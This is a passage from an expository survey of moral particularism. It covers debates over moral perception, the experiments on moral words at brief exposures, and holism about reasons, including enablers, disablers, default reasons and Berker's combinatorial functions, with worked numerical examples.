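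The snake comparison is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone perceives the wrongness of what the hoodlums are doing. If the cat had caught fire by accident, Norma would presumably feel much the same horror and Pathos would still feel little. The experiments used pictures of sad faces, not of wrongdoing. So the difference between Norma and Pathos seems to depend on suffering, which is bad whatever its cause. Werner claims only that experience can represent badness, and it would take a further argument to show that people also perceive wrongness.

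### Trained judgement

Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, grants that experience can represent more than colours and shapes, and that people's beliefs and moods can affect what they perceive. He also grants that the cat strikes Norma as the victim of something bad, and that this impression is part of her overall experience, but he denies that it is part of the perceptual component. On his account, Norma's background beliefs and emotional habits take her from what she sees to the thought that it is bad so quickly that she doesn't notice any step.

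His first comparison is with Marie, a physicist who looks at a trail of bubbles in a cloud chamber and says she can just see a proton going by. Her reaction reliably tracks protons, she wouldn't easily have it if no proton were there, and she forms the belief at once. Her reaction therefore meets the same conditions as Norma's. But this hardly shows that Marie's visual experience represents protons. It seems at least as likely that she makes a trained scientific judgement out of habit.

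Väyrynen adds a real-life case. Greg, an experienced wine maker, says he tastes various qualities in a wine and classes it as fine on that basis. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness itself. Both recognize fine wine, and on some days Greg's verdict comes faster than usual and Michael's slower. Väyrynen thinks they have the same ability and differ only in how immediate the verdict feels.

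Finally, Väyrynen points out that something can strike a person as bad when they look at a photograph of a street child, read a report or imagine a hit-and-run. A theory on which Norma perceives badness needs a second ability to explain these reactions, whereas Väyrynen's needs only one, which works on whatever a person perceives, imagines or believes.

A defender of moral perception could answer that moral appearances are stubborn in the way that illusions are. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, burning the cat might still seem wrong to a utilitarian who has an excellent justification for it. Väyrynen replies that habits of thought and emotion are stubborn too. He also compares how people check appearances they doubt. Someone who suspects that a barn is only a painted front goes closer or walks round it. When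 people suspect that an act only seems wrong, they usually check as they would check a line of thought, by imagining the act from another person's position or asking whether they have overlooked something relevant.

These arguments don't prove that badness never appears in experience, but they leave little reason to suppose that it does. They don't help particularists either. In the simplest version of Väyrynen's account, which he offers as an illustration, the background belief is a moral principle that takes effect when a scene matches it. But he allows that Norma may be recognizing a pattern she couldn't put into words, and Harman later became interested in inference directly from known cases to new ones.

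### Moral words at brief exposures

Psychologists have tested whether morality affects what people can see, though with words rather than acts. In *The Moral Pop-Out Effect*, Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel (2014) ran three experiments in which strings of letters flashed for a few hundredths of a second before a mask covered them, and participants decided whether each string was a word. They recognized moral words more often than non-moral ones when the exposure was close to the limit of awareness, but not when the string went by too fast to see or stayed up long enough to read easily.

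Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced Visual Awareness for Morality and Pajamas?*, suggested semantic priming as a more mundane explanation. Reading a word makes words with related meanings easier to recognize for a while. Moral words such as "punishment" and "victim" are related in this way, but the comparison words had no common theme. In three experiments, Firestone and Scholl used the same method with other categories and found that fashion words such as "pajamas" and "stiletto" popped out too, though nobody supposes that human vision is specially tuned to fashion. They concluded that the effect comes from memory, which is always involved in recognizing words, and that it has no bearing on perception.

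Gantman, Van Bavel and three colleagues repeated the word task in *The Time Course of Moral Perception* (2020) while recording electrical activity in participants' brains. Participants again did better with moral words. Their brain activity differed between words and non-words from about 200 milliseconds after the string appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. The advantage seems real, but repeating the task doesn't rule out priming, since related words would presumably prime one another in this experiment too.

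At most, these results would show that people are quick to pick up morally loaded material. That fits what Blum says about noticing, but nobody in the experiments saw anything wrong being done. Jonna Vance and Preston Werner defend the more modest view that human attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant properties. Hutton (2023) objects in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that attention can't explain how people revise their deepest moral beliefs, and thinks that emotion may.

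### Perceiving wrongness through its grounds

In *Moral Perception* (2013), Robert Audi holds that people perceive wrongness by perceiving the ordinary properties that make an act wrong, rather than as they would perceive a colour. One of his examples is watching soldiers shoot citizens who are peacefully criticizing their government. You see the injustice by seeing the shooting. Another is seeing a man violently seize an old man's wallet. Here a felt sense of wrongdoing and the sight of the facts that make the act wrong combine into a single experience. Väyrynen reads Audi as stopping short of the claim that wrongness is part of perceptual content, though other readers are less sure. In *Moral Perception Defended* (2015), Audi discusses how much room his account leaves for different views of what moral properties are and how people know about them.

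Audi is not a particularist, and elsewhere he defends a set of basic duties much like Ross's. His account of perception is consistent with those duties. An observer can perceive the wrong by perceiving the violent theft whenever such theft counts against an act, whether that is always or only sometimes.

The account is most convincing when an observer can see what makes the act wrong, as with the wallet. But Väyrynen argues that the properties that make an act wrong are often complicated and partly historical or social, and that nobody could perceive all of them. In the shooting case, the observer has to take the people in the square for citizens peacefully voicing criticism, which goes well beyond perceiving shapes and sounds. Some of what matters isn't visible at the scene, as in Blum's taxi example.

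Metapsychology's review of Audi's *Moral Perception* raises a different problem. If anyone who can perceive the ordinary facts can also perceive wrongness, it is puzzling that people disagree about ethics as much as they do. Audi replies that disagreement threatens objectivity only when the people who disagree are equally rational and thoughtful and have considered the same evidence equally carefully. He thinks that such people seldom, if ever, disagree, and that we are rarely justified in believing that an opponent meets this standard. This seems too convenient, because if it is so hard to tell whether an opponent has been as careful as we have, it must also be hard to tell that we have been more careful.

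### What the observer already has to know

Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, argues that even if wrongness does appear in experience, people couldn't get all their moral knowledge from perception. He begins with a couple, Norm and Vera, who are driving when a bus cuts them off. Norm sees that Vera is angry. He sees her anger by seeing her scowl, and she would have looked angry to him even if she had been acting. So his perception gives him knowledge only if he already knows something about how scowls are connected with anger.

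Faraci thinks that someone who perceives wrongness in a real cat-burning would also perceive it in a convincing fake with an animatronic cat and holographic fire. The perception of wrongness must therefore rest on the perception of ordinary features. It gives the observer knowledge only if he knows that those features make an act wrong, and Faraci calls this kind of principle a moral bridge principle. The observer might have learned the principle from experience, by noticing that wrongness and cat-burning go together. But then each of those earlier perceptions of wrongness relied on another principle, perhaps that causing suffering is wrong, which he must also have learned somehow. To avoid an endless regress, at least some of his moral knowledge must come from something other than perception.

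Sarah McGrath describes a case that seems not to fit. Alice believes on scriptural authority that homosexuality is wrong. She gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship. She hasn't discovered a feature that excuses it, because her principles allow no excuse. Faraci answers that McGrath can't simply stipulate that Alice's new belief didn't depend on ordinary features of the relationship, any more than Norm can claim to have seen Vera's anger without relying on her face. That seems right, since Alice would probably have reached a different view if Bob had bullied Chuck. But it is harder to believe that she already knew a principle connecting what she saw with permissibility, when the only principles she accepted implied that the relationship was wrong. A particularist could say that she learned to judge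 the relationship before she had a new principle to judge it by.

Werner's reply in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* is more favorable to particularists. He can effortlessly tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear, but he has no beliefs about the differences in tone that let him do it. His auditory system reliably identifies the instrument from its sound, which is enough for knowledge. A person's perceptual system might identify wrongness from the sight of a burning cat in the same way, without her knowing or even believing any principle.

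Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, concedes that Werner may be right about this but argues that one still has to explain why the system is reliable. The explanation is fairly simple for chairs, because people learn what chairs are through repeated perceptions of chair-like objects, some of which turn out to be mistaken. Faraci doubts that most moral realists can explain moral reliability this way, since learning by experience which acts are wrong would require independent experiences of wrongness. If an explicit belief would be undermined by the fact that a person merely absorbed it from her culture, her perceptual reactions are undermined just as much when she acquired them the same way. Perception then has no advantage over intuition as a source of moral knowledge.

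Smithies offers a way to stop the regress without perception or principles. He thinks you can deduce that the teenagers are doing something wrong just from the fact that they are torturing a cat for fun. Philosophers usually add the premise that torturing cats for fun is always wrong, because they follow Hume in thinking that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone. Smithies replies that this premise isn't needed. Moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, so the facts about what the teenagers are doing already guarantee that it is wrong. This also explains why you would lose your moral knowledge if a trusted expert told you, falsely, that you were watching a play. You would no longer have the premise from which you deduced your conclusion.

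Particularists might welcome a theory on which people know about cases before they know principles. But the theory works only if some fact short enough for a person to grasp guarantees the verdict, and particularists tend to think that further facts could always change the verdict. It is also doubtful that every guarantee allows a deduction. If a glass contains water, it is guaranteed to contain H2O, but someone who knows no chemistry can't deduce this. Smithies discusses both objections at length.

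### Acts not yet done and imaginary cases

Tom has to decide whether to be honest with Maya before he says anything, when there is no honest answer yet for him to perceive. Most useful moral judgement also has to come before the act. People also make confident judgements about cases that will never happen, including most of the cases in books on ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* lists the problem of explaining such knowledge among the main objections to moral perception.

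A perceptual theorist could say that people learn about present cases by perception and extend what they learn to other cases by induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate, defenders of the perceptual model have not said this. It would be awkward for particularists to say, since they deny that a feature must matter in the next case because it mattered in the last. Werner allows that people may also know moral truths by intuition, without perceiving anything. But if Tom can know by intuition what to do before he does it, a bystander could presumably also know by intuition that burning a cat is wrong, and would need perception only to learn the facts.

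Dancy accepts that particularists must explain how people learn from imaginary cases. His example is an argument about the Elgin Marbles, the Greek sculptures in the British Museum. Suppose that the trustee of an orphan's estate sells part of it to a collector for too little and keeps the money. When the orphan grows up, he asks for his property back. The collector surely has some moral obligation to return it, so, by analogy, Britain should return the marbles. Dancy sees two difficulties with this argument, though it seems reasonable. First, an imagined case leaves most of its background blank, and something in the real case might cancel the feature that mattered in the story. Second, to rule this out, one would already have to know which features of the real case matter, which would make the story unnecessary.

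He answers that such cases serve as reminders. Someone with a lot of experience, real or imagined, has a long checklist of things that can matter, much as a mechanic who has worked on many engines knows where to look for a fault. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, thinks this leaves something out. In the Second Book of Samuel, King David has taken another man's wife and arranged the man's death. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb. David is furious with the rich man, and Nathan tells David that he is that man. Jackson argues that a story can change the background against which a person judges, not just add an item to a checklist. He uses John Dewey's account of imagination to explain how this could happen without a principle.

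The story is also awkward for anyone who gives perception priority. David knew every detail of his own conduct and saw nothing wrong with it, but he condemned the rich man at once after hearing a few sentences about people he had never seen.

### Knowing what is a reason for what

Tom learns by observation that Maya has eight months of savings. It is less obvious that he also learns by observation that this is a reason to be honest with her. Once he knows the facts, he can think about what they count in favour of without observing anything more. Philosophers call knowledge a priori when, like knowledge of arithmetic, it doesn't rest on experience. Dancy accepts that people know a priori what is a reason for what.

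Dancy also thinks that the same fact might not have been a reason. If Maya were dying, the size of her savings might not affect what Tom should say about the book. A truth that could have been false is contingent, and people normally have to investigate to learn contingent truths, such as whether there is milk in the fridge. Dancy seems committed to a priori knowledge of contingent truths, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that he accepts this. McKeever and Ridge criticize him for it, and other particularists have tried to avoid the commitment.

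Philosophers recognize some contingent truths that people can know a priori. For example, anyone who thinks "I am here now" can know without looking that it is true, even though she might have been elsewhere. But she can know this because of what "I," "here" and "now" mean, and nothing similar explains how Tom knows that Maya's savings matter.

A particularist could divide Tom's knowledge in two. He knows from experience what the circumstances are, and he knows a priori that in exactly those circumstances the savings are a reason for honesty. Supervenience makes the a priori part a necessary truth, but it is hardly a principle, since it may never apply to anyone else. However, Tom doesn't know all the circumstances. He has to assume that nothing he has overlooked stops the savings from mattering, and a generalist will ask how he can be entitled to assume this without some general idea of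 what could stop them.

Smith draws on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in arguing that nobody could recognize a reason just by looking closely at the present case. Sellars attacked the "Myth of the Given", the idea that some experiences require no concepts or earlier knowledge and yet justify what a person goes on to believe. He thought that no experience could do both, because a person can use an experience as evidence only if she already understands a good deal. Smith describes a "Myth of the Moral Given", the idea that a person can take in a reason just by being in its presence, even while refusing to draw on any other case.

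He doesn't think particularists have to believe the myth, and he credits Dancy with moving away from it. In *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy writes that people can discern reasons but that "our ability to do so is not sensory". He compares this ability to judging similarity. Suppose two architects have each designed a house and a block of flats, and you want to know whether the houses are more alike than the blocks. You have to look at the buildings, but looking and listing their similarities and differences isn't enough, because some similarities are more telling than others and you have to judge which. Dancy thinks you can know the answer even though there is no method for reaching it.

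This gives up the claim that we literally perceive reasons, but still allows that we literally perceive some moral features. Dancy wrote in 2010 that he could perceive the rudeness of a gesture, or that it was someone's turn. Väyrynen calls this move appealing but risky, because philosophers dispute whether words for thick concepts like rudeness are evaluative in meaning.

The comparison with similarity also needs a way to tell a correct judgement from a confident one. Smith borrows Gareth Evans's suggestion that a remark that one thing looks like another counts as a judgement only if the speaker would withdraw it when he couldn't get others to agree. Requiring agreement gives some protection against private whims, but less against shared mistakes, such as when a school's whole staff sees insolence in the same boys.

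A generalist may suspect that anyone who can tell which similarities matter must tacitly know principles about similarity. Smith expects that no one could write such principles down, because the importance of a similarity depends on what else is in the comparison. For example, flat roofs might be the most important similarity between two buildings in a town of steep gables, but hardly matter where every roof is flat.

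## Reasons that change with context

Particularists reject even Ross's modest list of duties because they accept holism about reasons. On Dancy's definition, which Schroeder quotes, a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite. Atomism, the opposing view, holds that a feature that is a reason in one case must remain a reason in every other case and keep the same polarity, or valence, in the wording Donnan (2008) takes from Dancy.

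Atomism and holism disagree about whether a feature's valence can change with context, and an atomist can accept that its weight does. Ross had no general rule for how much a promise weighs, but he still counts as an atomist because he thought it always weighs something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate points out that holism, as a claim about what is possible, could be true even if some features were in fact reasons, with the same force, in every case. An atomist therefore can't refute holism by collecting cases in which cruelty counts against an act. A few examples of features that vary can't establish holism either, because it is a claim about every reason.

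### Promises and drugs

Suppose Tom has promised Maya to read her next novel too. Normally this gives him a reason to read it. But if Maya got the promise by threatening to show his old love letters to his colleagues, Dancy would say that the promise gives him no reason at all. An atomist can reply that the promise still counts a little in favour of reading the novel, but that the threat counts more strongly against it.

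We can choose between these descriptions by asking what Tom owes Maya if he never opens the book. The person in Ross's example who stops to help at an accident owes his friend an explanation, and maybe some way of making it up to her. Väyrynen notes that an outweighed reason can leave duties of this kind. Tom doesn't seem to owe Maya anything. This favours holism about promises, though an atomist could insist that Tom had a reason that was just too weak to leave any such duty.

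Dancy's other standard example is about reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you know that you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Now the thing's looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. The reason has reversed instead of disappearing, and it would be strange to insist that looking red still counts slightly in favour of its being red. Dancy thinks that reasons for belief and reasons for action have the same structure, so he would find it odd if moral reasons alone were atomistic.

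The example is more convincing about belief than about morality. How a thing looks is evidence, and what evidence supports depends on how it is connected with the facts, so it should change when that connection changes. But the cruelty of an act is supposed to be part of what makes the act wrong, not just evidence that it is wrong. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) reports two examples that particularists give about action. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but allegedly not if you had stolen it. The pleasure an act would bring is normally a reason to do it, but when someone tortures a cat for fun, particularists think the pleasure counts against doing it.

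### Enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators

Holists can describe these cases only if they distinguish a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. Maya's threat stops Tom's promise from being a reason to read her novel, but it isn't itself a reason against reading it. A condition that stops something from being a reason is a disabler, though many philosophers say "defeater". An enabler is a condition that a feature needs in order to be a reason. Väyrynen's example is that the promised act must be morally permissible. Reading Maya's novel is permissible, but that doesn't count in favour of reading it, since Tom may permissibly read any other book in the shop. If she had instead sent him a private diary that she stole from a neighbour, his promise might give him no reason to read it.

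Other conditions make a reason stronger or weaker without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of a funny remark. The humour is a reason to make the remark if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an enabler. If the remark is also offensive, that may disable the humour, which then doesn't count in favour of the remark. If the mood is too sombre, the humour counts for more than usual, so the mood is an intensifier. An attenuator makes a reason weaker, as when somebody has just made much the same joke.

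One fact can play more than one of these roles. The offensiveness can disable the humour and also be a reason to keep quiet. So showing that a fact is a disabler doesn't rule out that it is also a reason.

### Default reasons

Some particularists think that any feature could be a reason in suitable circumstances. If a kidnapper announces that he will shoot every hostage with red shoelaces, the fact that a hostage's laces are red is a reason to help her change them. Critics complain that this view "flattens the moral landscape". If killing and shoelace colour both matter in some cases and not in others, it can seem that we have no more reason to look out for one than for the other.

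Holism doesn't by itself imply that every feature could be a reason, let alone that all features are equally likely to be. Particularists can expect killing to matter almost every time and shoelaces almost never. But critics want more than a difference in frequency, since most people think that killing matters because of what it is, and that shoelaces matter only when something unusual has happened.

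Dancy and others try to capture this difference with default reasons. A default reason counts for or against an act unless something disables it, whereas any other feature counts only if something enables it. If someone's pain isn't bad, something must explain why not, but if it is bad, no further explanation is needed. The colour of shoelaces does need something to explain why it matters when it does, such as the kidnapper's announcement.

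McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because all but the most modest ways of drawing the distinction are either implausible or do too little to restore the difference between pain and shoelaces. A modest version might be the advice to assume that pain matters until one learns otherwise. The advice is sensible, but it may reflect only how often pain has mattered in the situations people usually face.

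A version about pain or promises themselves is harder to state than it looks. The same facts can be described as coercion disabling a promise or as freedom from coercion enabling it. A promise is a default reason on the first description but not on the second. Particularists therefore need grounds for preferring one description, and ordinary habits of speech provide only weak grounds.

### From holism to particularism

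Particularists use holism to argue against moral principles. A pro tanto principle against lying implies that lying always counts against an act, even if other reasons outweigh it. If holism is true, the fact that an act is a lie may count against it in one case and not count at all in another, so this principle and others of the same form are false. Principles about overall verdicts fail too, because those verdicts depend on reasons that vary with context.

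Schroeder reports that Dancy later admitted he had sometimes been "rash enough" to claim that holism makes moral principles impossible. Some of Dancy's critics deny that reasons vary as he says, while others accept that they do but deny that this threatens principles.

### Larger reasons that never vary

Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz think that holists' examples describe reasons incompletely. In Väyrynen's illustration, my reason to fix your bike is that I made an informed and uncoerced promise to fix it, that fixing it isn't morally impermissible, and so on for every other relevant condition, not simply that I promised. If I had promised under duress, part of that reason would be missing, so this wouldn't be a case of the same reason losing its force.

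In his part of the two-part symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity sets out the case for larger reasons before rejecting it. One argument for them is that a fact can be a reason only if it is sufficient for there to be a reason. The fact that I would enjoy something isn't sufficient, since I might enjoy it maliciously. So my reason to do it must include the fact that the enjoyment is of an acceptable kind.

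Raz argues from the premise that nothing about value is arbitrary. If enjoyment is a reason in one case but not in another, some difference between the cases must explain this. Holists put that difference outside the reason, so they must accept that some things relevant to evaluating an act aren't part of the reasons for or against it. Raz rejects this because he thinks a reason just is whatever counts for or against an act.

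Crisp points out that the holists' cases are easy to tell apart using words for virtues and vices. Doing something enjoyable is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, and only some lies are dishonest. Prudence always counts in favor of an action, and cruelty and dishonesty always count against it, so he takes these to be the ultimate reasons.

Dancy answers that these critics confuse the facts that favour an act with the conditions that must hold for those facts to favour it. If I promised to fix your bike, my promise favours fixing it. The fact that nobody threatened me into promising doesn't favour fixing it, but it belongs in a full explanation of why my promise is a reason. Such an explanation therefore includes facts that aren't part of the reason.

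Cullity supports a similar answer by pointing out that what belongs in an explanation depends on what is normal. If the trees beside a vineyard normally flower before the harvest but didn't this year, this may help explain why birds damaged so many of the grapes. If the trees never flower that early, it would be odd to mention them, even if early flowers would have saved the grapes. Cullity thinks that a reason must be something that could motivate a rational person, and that to be motivated is to explain to oneself what one is doing. When I go to the pub, my reason is that I would enjoy it. I might have stayed at home if going had been imprudent, but that doesn't make the prudence of going my reason.

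Cullity replies to Raz that malice can explain the difference between two cases and still be one of the reasons. Malice is a reason against doing something malicious, even though its absence is no part of my reason for doing something enjoyable. This seems right about malice, but it works less well for Tom's promise. The threat explains why Tom has no reason to read the novel, but it isn't a reason against reading it. In this case, holists have to accept that something can be relevant to what a person has reason to do without counting for or against it, which Raz finds unacceptable. That doesn't seem so bad, since the fact that Tom can read is also relevant without counting for or against reading the novel.

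If a reason has to include every condition that could have made a difference, it may also end up including the whole situation. Atomism would then be true, but only because exactly similar cases can't differ morally, which particularists already accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the related worry that such large reasons would seldom recur and that it would be hard to say anyone acts for them. An atomist can avoid these problems by showing that the list of conditions is short, but none of the three arguments shows that it is.

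Dancy may be right about promises and enjoyment but wrong about some other reasons. Cullity thinks some reasons vary and others don't. For example, he thinks inflicting suffering on others for one's own enjoyment always counts against an act. Even if somebody has to harm an evil megalomaniac to save the world, it would be wrong to harm him for fun. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp makes a similar claim about causing suffering to a non-rational being. He also objects that Dancy's examples all concern reasons that aren't ultimate.

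According to Berker, Dancy has conceded that there may be a "privileged few" reasons whose valence never changes, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. Dancy can say that these reasons are constant because of their content, not because reasons must be constant, which protects his account of what a reason is. But a generalist who wants to list things that always count against an act might think he has conceded one.

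### Writing the variation down

McKeever and Ridge can accept holism. They point out that a feature can change its valence in a completely regular way, and that we can state that regularity as a principle.

Suppose that pleasure counts +3 in favour of an act unless it is malicious, in which case it counts −3. Let p be 1 if the act brings pleasure and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be 1 if malice is present and 0 if it isn't. What the pleasure contributes is then:

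value = 3p − 6pm

| Case | p | m | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pleasure nor malice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure without malice | 1 | 0 | +3 |
| Malice without pleasure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malicious pleasure | 1 | 1 | −3 |

No sum of separate weights for p and m fits all four cases. Such a sum has the form a + bp + cm, where a, b and c are fixed numbers. The case with neither feature requires a to be 0. Pleasure alone then requires b to be 3, and malice alone requires c to be 0. The sum for malicious pleasure is therefore +3, but the correct value is −3. The sum fails because it gives pleasure the same effect whether or not malice is present. In these cases, pleasure adds 3 without malice and subtracts 3 with it. Holists say that reasons can change in this way, yet the whole rule for these cases fits on one line.

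The other conditions are as easy to write down. If d is 1 when a disabler is present, the pleasure contributes 3p(1 − d), which is zero when d is 1. If the pleasure needs an enabler, it contributes 3pe, where e is 1 when the enabler is present. If an intensifier doubles its weight, it contributes 3p(1 + i), where i is 1 when the intensifier is present. If malice is also a reason against the act in its own right, one can subtract another 2m, say, from the total. A principle can therefore include the distinctions holists draw, though they make it longer.

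The same formula also shows why the dispute about larger reasons is so hard to settle. Since 3p − 6pm equals 3p(1 − m) − 3pm, one can treat innocent pleasure and malicious pleasure as two separate features with constant weights of +3 and −3. An atomist will say that these are the real reasons, while a holist will say that there is one reason, pleasure, and that malice reverses it. Both get the same value in every case, so no example of this kind could show which is right. This hardly matters to a generalist, since either description gives her a principle.

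Some of the best-known generalists seem to have held views like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kant arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise doesn't count at all. If so, he was a holist about happiness but still a generalist.

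The example with pleasure and malice is easy because it has only two features. A similar principle about promises would have to require that the promise was informed and uncoerced, that the person who received it hasn't released the promiser, that keeping it involves nothing impermissible, and perhaps much else. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations. Holism is compatible with a short rule covering them all, but also with the shortest rule being hardly shorter than a list of the cases.

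McKeever and Ridge argue that the list of enablers and disablers must at least be finite. People sometimes know what is right in a particular case, and under holism they can know it only if they are sensitive to everything that might have disabled the reasons they see. Creatures with limited minds couldn't manage this if the possible disablers were endless. Väyrynen thinks McKeever and Ridge still need to explain why the limits of human knowledge should constrain how complex moral facts are. It is also unclear whether a person has to be sensitive to every possible disabler. You can know your car is parked outside without being able to detect every way it might have been moved.

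### Cosmic accidents

Dancy now accepts that holism is logically consistent with principles. But he argues that, if holism is true, it would be a "cosmic accident" for reasons to behave in a way that principles could capture. In his view, a feature can be a reason in some contexts without following a regular pattern across them, and moral judgements can be true whether or not there is such a pattern.

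Generalists answer that whether the pattern is an accident depends on why the reasons vary. Suppose that being good simply is being non-malicious pleasure, just as being water is being H2O. Then pleasure makes something good only when it isn't malicious, and this is no more an accident than water containing hydrogen. McKeever and Ridge use this theory of goodness, whether or not it is true, to show that holism alone doesn't settle whether a pattern is accidental.

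Cullity offers an explanation that doesn't require such an ambitious theory. Enjoyment is always enjoyment of something, and if that thing is bad, so that nobody should enjoy it, the enjoyment doesn't count in favour of the act. Similarly, people have no reason to keep promises or obey laws that serve an evil purpose. This explanation makes the exceptions look much less accidental, but it relies on the words "bad" and "evil". A particularist can ask whether anyone could identify the bad enjoyments without using a moral word, and holism is compatible with either answer.

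It is puzzling that Dancy kept the argument from holism after admitting that holism and principles are consistent. Schroeder suggests that Dancy's real target is the idea that there can be no reasons unless something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Ross's list is a clear example of this idea. The idea also explains why Raz and Crisp respond to each example of an enabler by looking for a more basic reason behind it.

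But Schroeder shows that someone can reject this idea and still be a generalist. According to one divine command theory, everything wrong is wrong because God forbids it. The theory can't add that disobeying God is wrong in itself. It has to say that disobedience is wrong because God forbids it, which already assumes that his commands have authority. So on this theory nothing is wrong in itself, yet one exceptionless principle covers every wrong act.

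So the talk of accidents supports a weaker conclusion than the one Dancy first drew. If holism is true, philosophers can't assume there must be principles just because there are reasons, but they also have no grounds for assuming there aren't any.

### What it means to count in favour

Berker argues that particularists have a problem even if holism is true. On the picture he attributes to them, ordinary facts about an act give rise to reasons, each reason has a valence and a weight, and together the reasons determine whether the act is right or wrong. Holism concerns the step from facts to reasons, but particularists also deny that reasons simply add up to a verdict. Berker uses "combinatorial function" for whatever takes all the reasons in a situation and yields the verdict, and he reads particularists as holding that nobody could write it down in finite terms. He thinks that if both steps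 are this variable, particularists no longer mean anything definite by "reason".

He compares their view with an altered version of Newton's physics. In Newton's actual theory, the gravitational pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and the distance and direction between them, and the total force on a body is the sum of the separate pulls. In the altered version, the pull between the same two bodies at the same distance could vanish or reverse depending on what else was nearby, and no formula would cover how the pulls combined. If a physicist in that world said that one body was pulling another to the left, it would be hard to know what she meant, because her claim would have no stable connection with where the bodies were or how they moved.

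One of several definitions Berker considers is that a reason is a feature that would settle what to do if nothing else were morally relevant. Holists can't accept this definition because it would stop reasons from changing with context. If lying would be wrong whenever nothing else was relevant, that is true whichever case one starts from, so lying would always be a reason against an act.

Dancy himself rejects the idea that a reason is a feature whose removal would weaken the case for the act. Suppose I do something for you partly because you are my friend. If you weren't my friend, the act might be even better, because I would be doing it for someone who isn't a friend. In that case, our friendship is a reason for the act even though removing it would strengthen the case.

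Particularists prefer to say that a reason contributes to making an act right, or simply that it counts in favour of the act. Berker thinks that this makes sense only if the reasons combine in certain ways. Let r₁ and r₂ be numbers for the valence and weight of two reasons, and suppose that r₁ is −2, so that it is a reason against the act:

- If the total is r₁ + r₂, this reason lowers it by 2.
- If the total is r₁³ + r₂, the reason lowers it by 8.
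- If the total is r₁² + r₂, the reason raises it by 4, so a supposed reason against the act helps to make it right.
- If the total is r₁ × r₂, the effect depends on the other reason. When r₂ is 3 the total is −6, and when r₂ is −3 it is +6.

Berker calls a function quasi-additive if reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it, even if not by their exact weight. Simple addition and the function with the cube are quasi-additive, but most possible functions aren't. Particularists therefore have to claim both that the combinatorial function is quasi-additive and that no one could write it down. Berker compares this to claiming that no finite formula gives a certain endless decimal, but that a 1 never comes directly after a 0 in it. That claim could be true, but it would be reasonable to ask how anyone knew it.

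Lechler (*Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, 2012) replies that particularists don't have to know the whole function. Suppose that the weights add up in some situations, that reasons against an act count double in others, and that no finite rule specifies which situations are which. In both kinds of situation, a reason against the act lowers the total. So a function can be quasi-additive even if nobody could write it down, and a person can know how a reason contributes in the present case without knowing how it would contribute in every other case.

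Berker anticipated a reply like this and objected that joining two well-behaved rules can produce a badly behaved one. For example, suppose the total is r₁ + r₂, minus 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10. A reason with a weight of +10 then lowers the total by 490. Lechler answers that only peculiar combinations cause this trouble, and that particularists can do without them. She adds that if reasons have behaved properly in every situation someone has considered, that is some evidence that they generally do.

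Lechler's doubling example shows that particularists' two claims are consistent with quasi-additivity, but her appeal to past cases is less persuasive. To check whether reasons against acts have always lowered the total, a person must already be able to tell which considerations were reasons against those acts, and Berker asked what it means to call a consideration a reason against an act.

Dancy has made his own position harder to defend by denying that every reason strengthens the side it is on. He compares reasons to rats, which may start fighting each other even when they are supposed to be allies. He illustrates this with a joke about a New York restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. The small portions are a second fault, but they apparently make the restaurant less bad, because there is less terrible food to eat. Lechler doesn't think the example works,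 since small portions aren't a fault at all when the food is terrible.

She offers a better example. Suppose you are choosing between a bar with live music and one without, and the live music counts +4 for the first bar. You learn that the musicians are bad, which counts −6, so the total falls to −2. Then you learn that they play folk music, which you don't much like, and that counts −1. But bad playing bothers you less in folk music, so it now counts only −4, and the total rises to 4 − 4 − 1, or −1. The folk music is a reason against going, but learning about it has made you less reluctant to go.

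Lechler distinguishes what a reason contributes directly, by counting for or against an act, from what it contributes indirectly, by changing the weight of other reasons. The folk music contributes −1 directly and +2 indirectly. She thinks talk of reasons makes sense as long as the direct contribution matches the valence, and that Dancy never denied this. On her reading, Dancy thinks people take in one fact at a time and revise their view of the whole situation as they go, rather than first determining the weight of every reason and then combining the results. Berker's functions leave this process out.

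This seems a fair account of how people decide which bar to go to. But it applies to how someone reaches a verdict, and Berker was also asking what makes the verdict true once all the facts are in. If direct contributions always match their valence, at least one exceptionless general claim about reasons is true, and particularists have to explain how they know it. They could say it is part of what "reason" means. Berker responds that if the meaning of the word can establish one such constraint, it might establish others, and with enough of them someone could write the function down after all.

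Berker suggests that particularists might do better to give up the idea, which many of their opponents share, that reasons are separate and have weights. McDowell's courageous soldier, who doesn't weigh the danger at all, fits that idea poorly.

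## Whether moral concepts follow a pattern that could be written down

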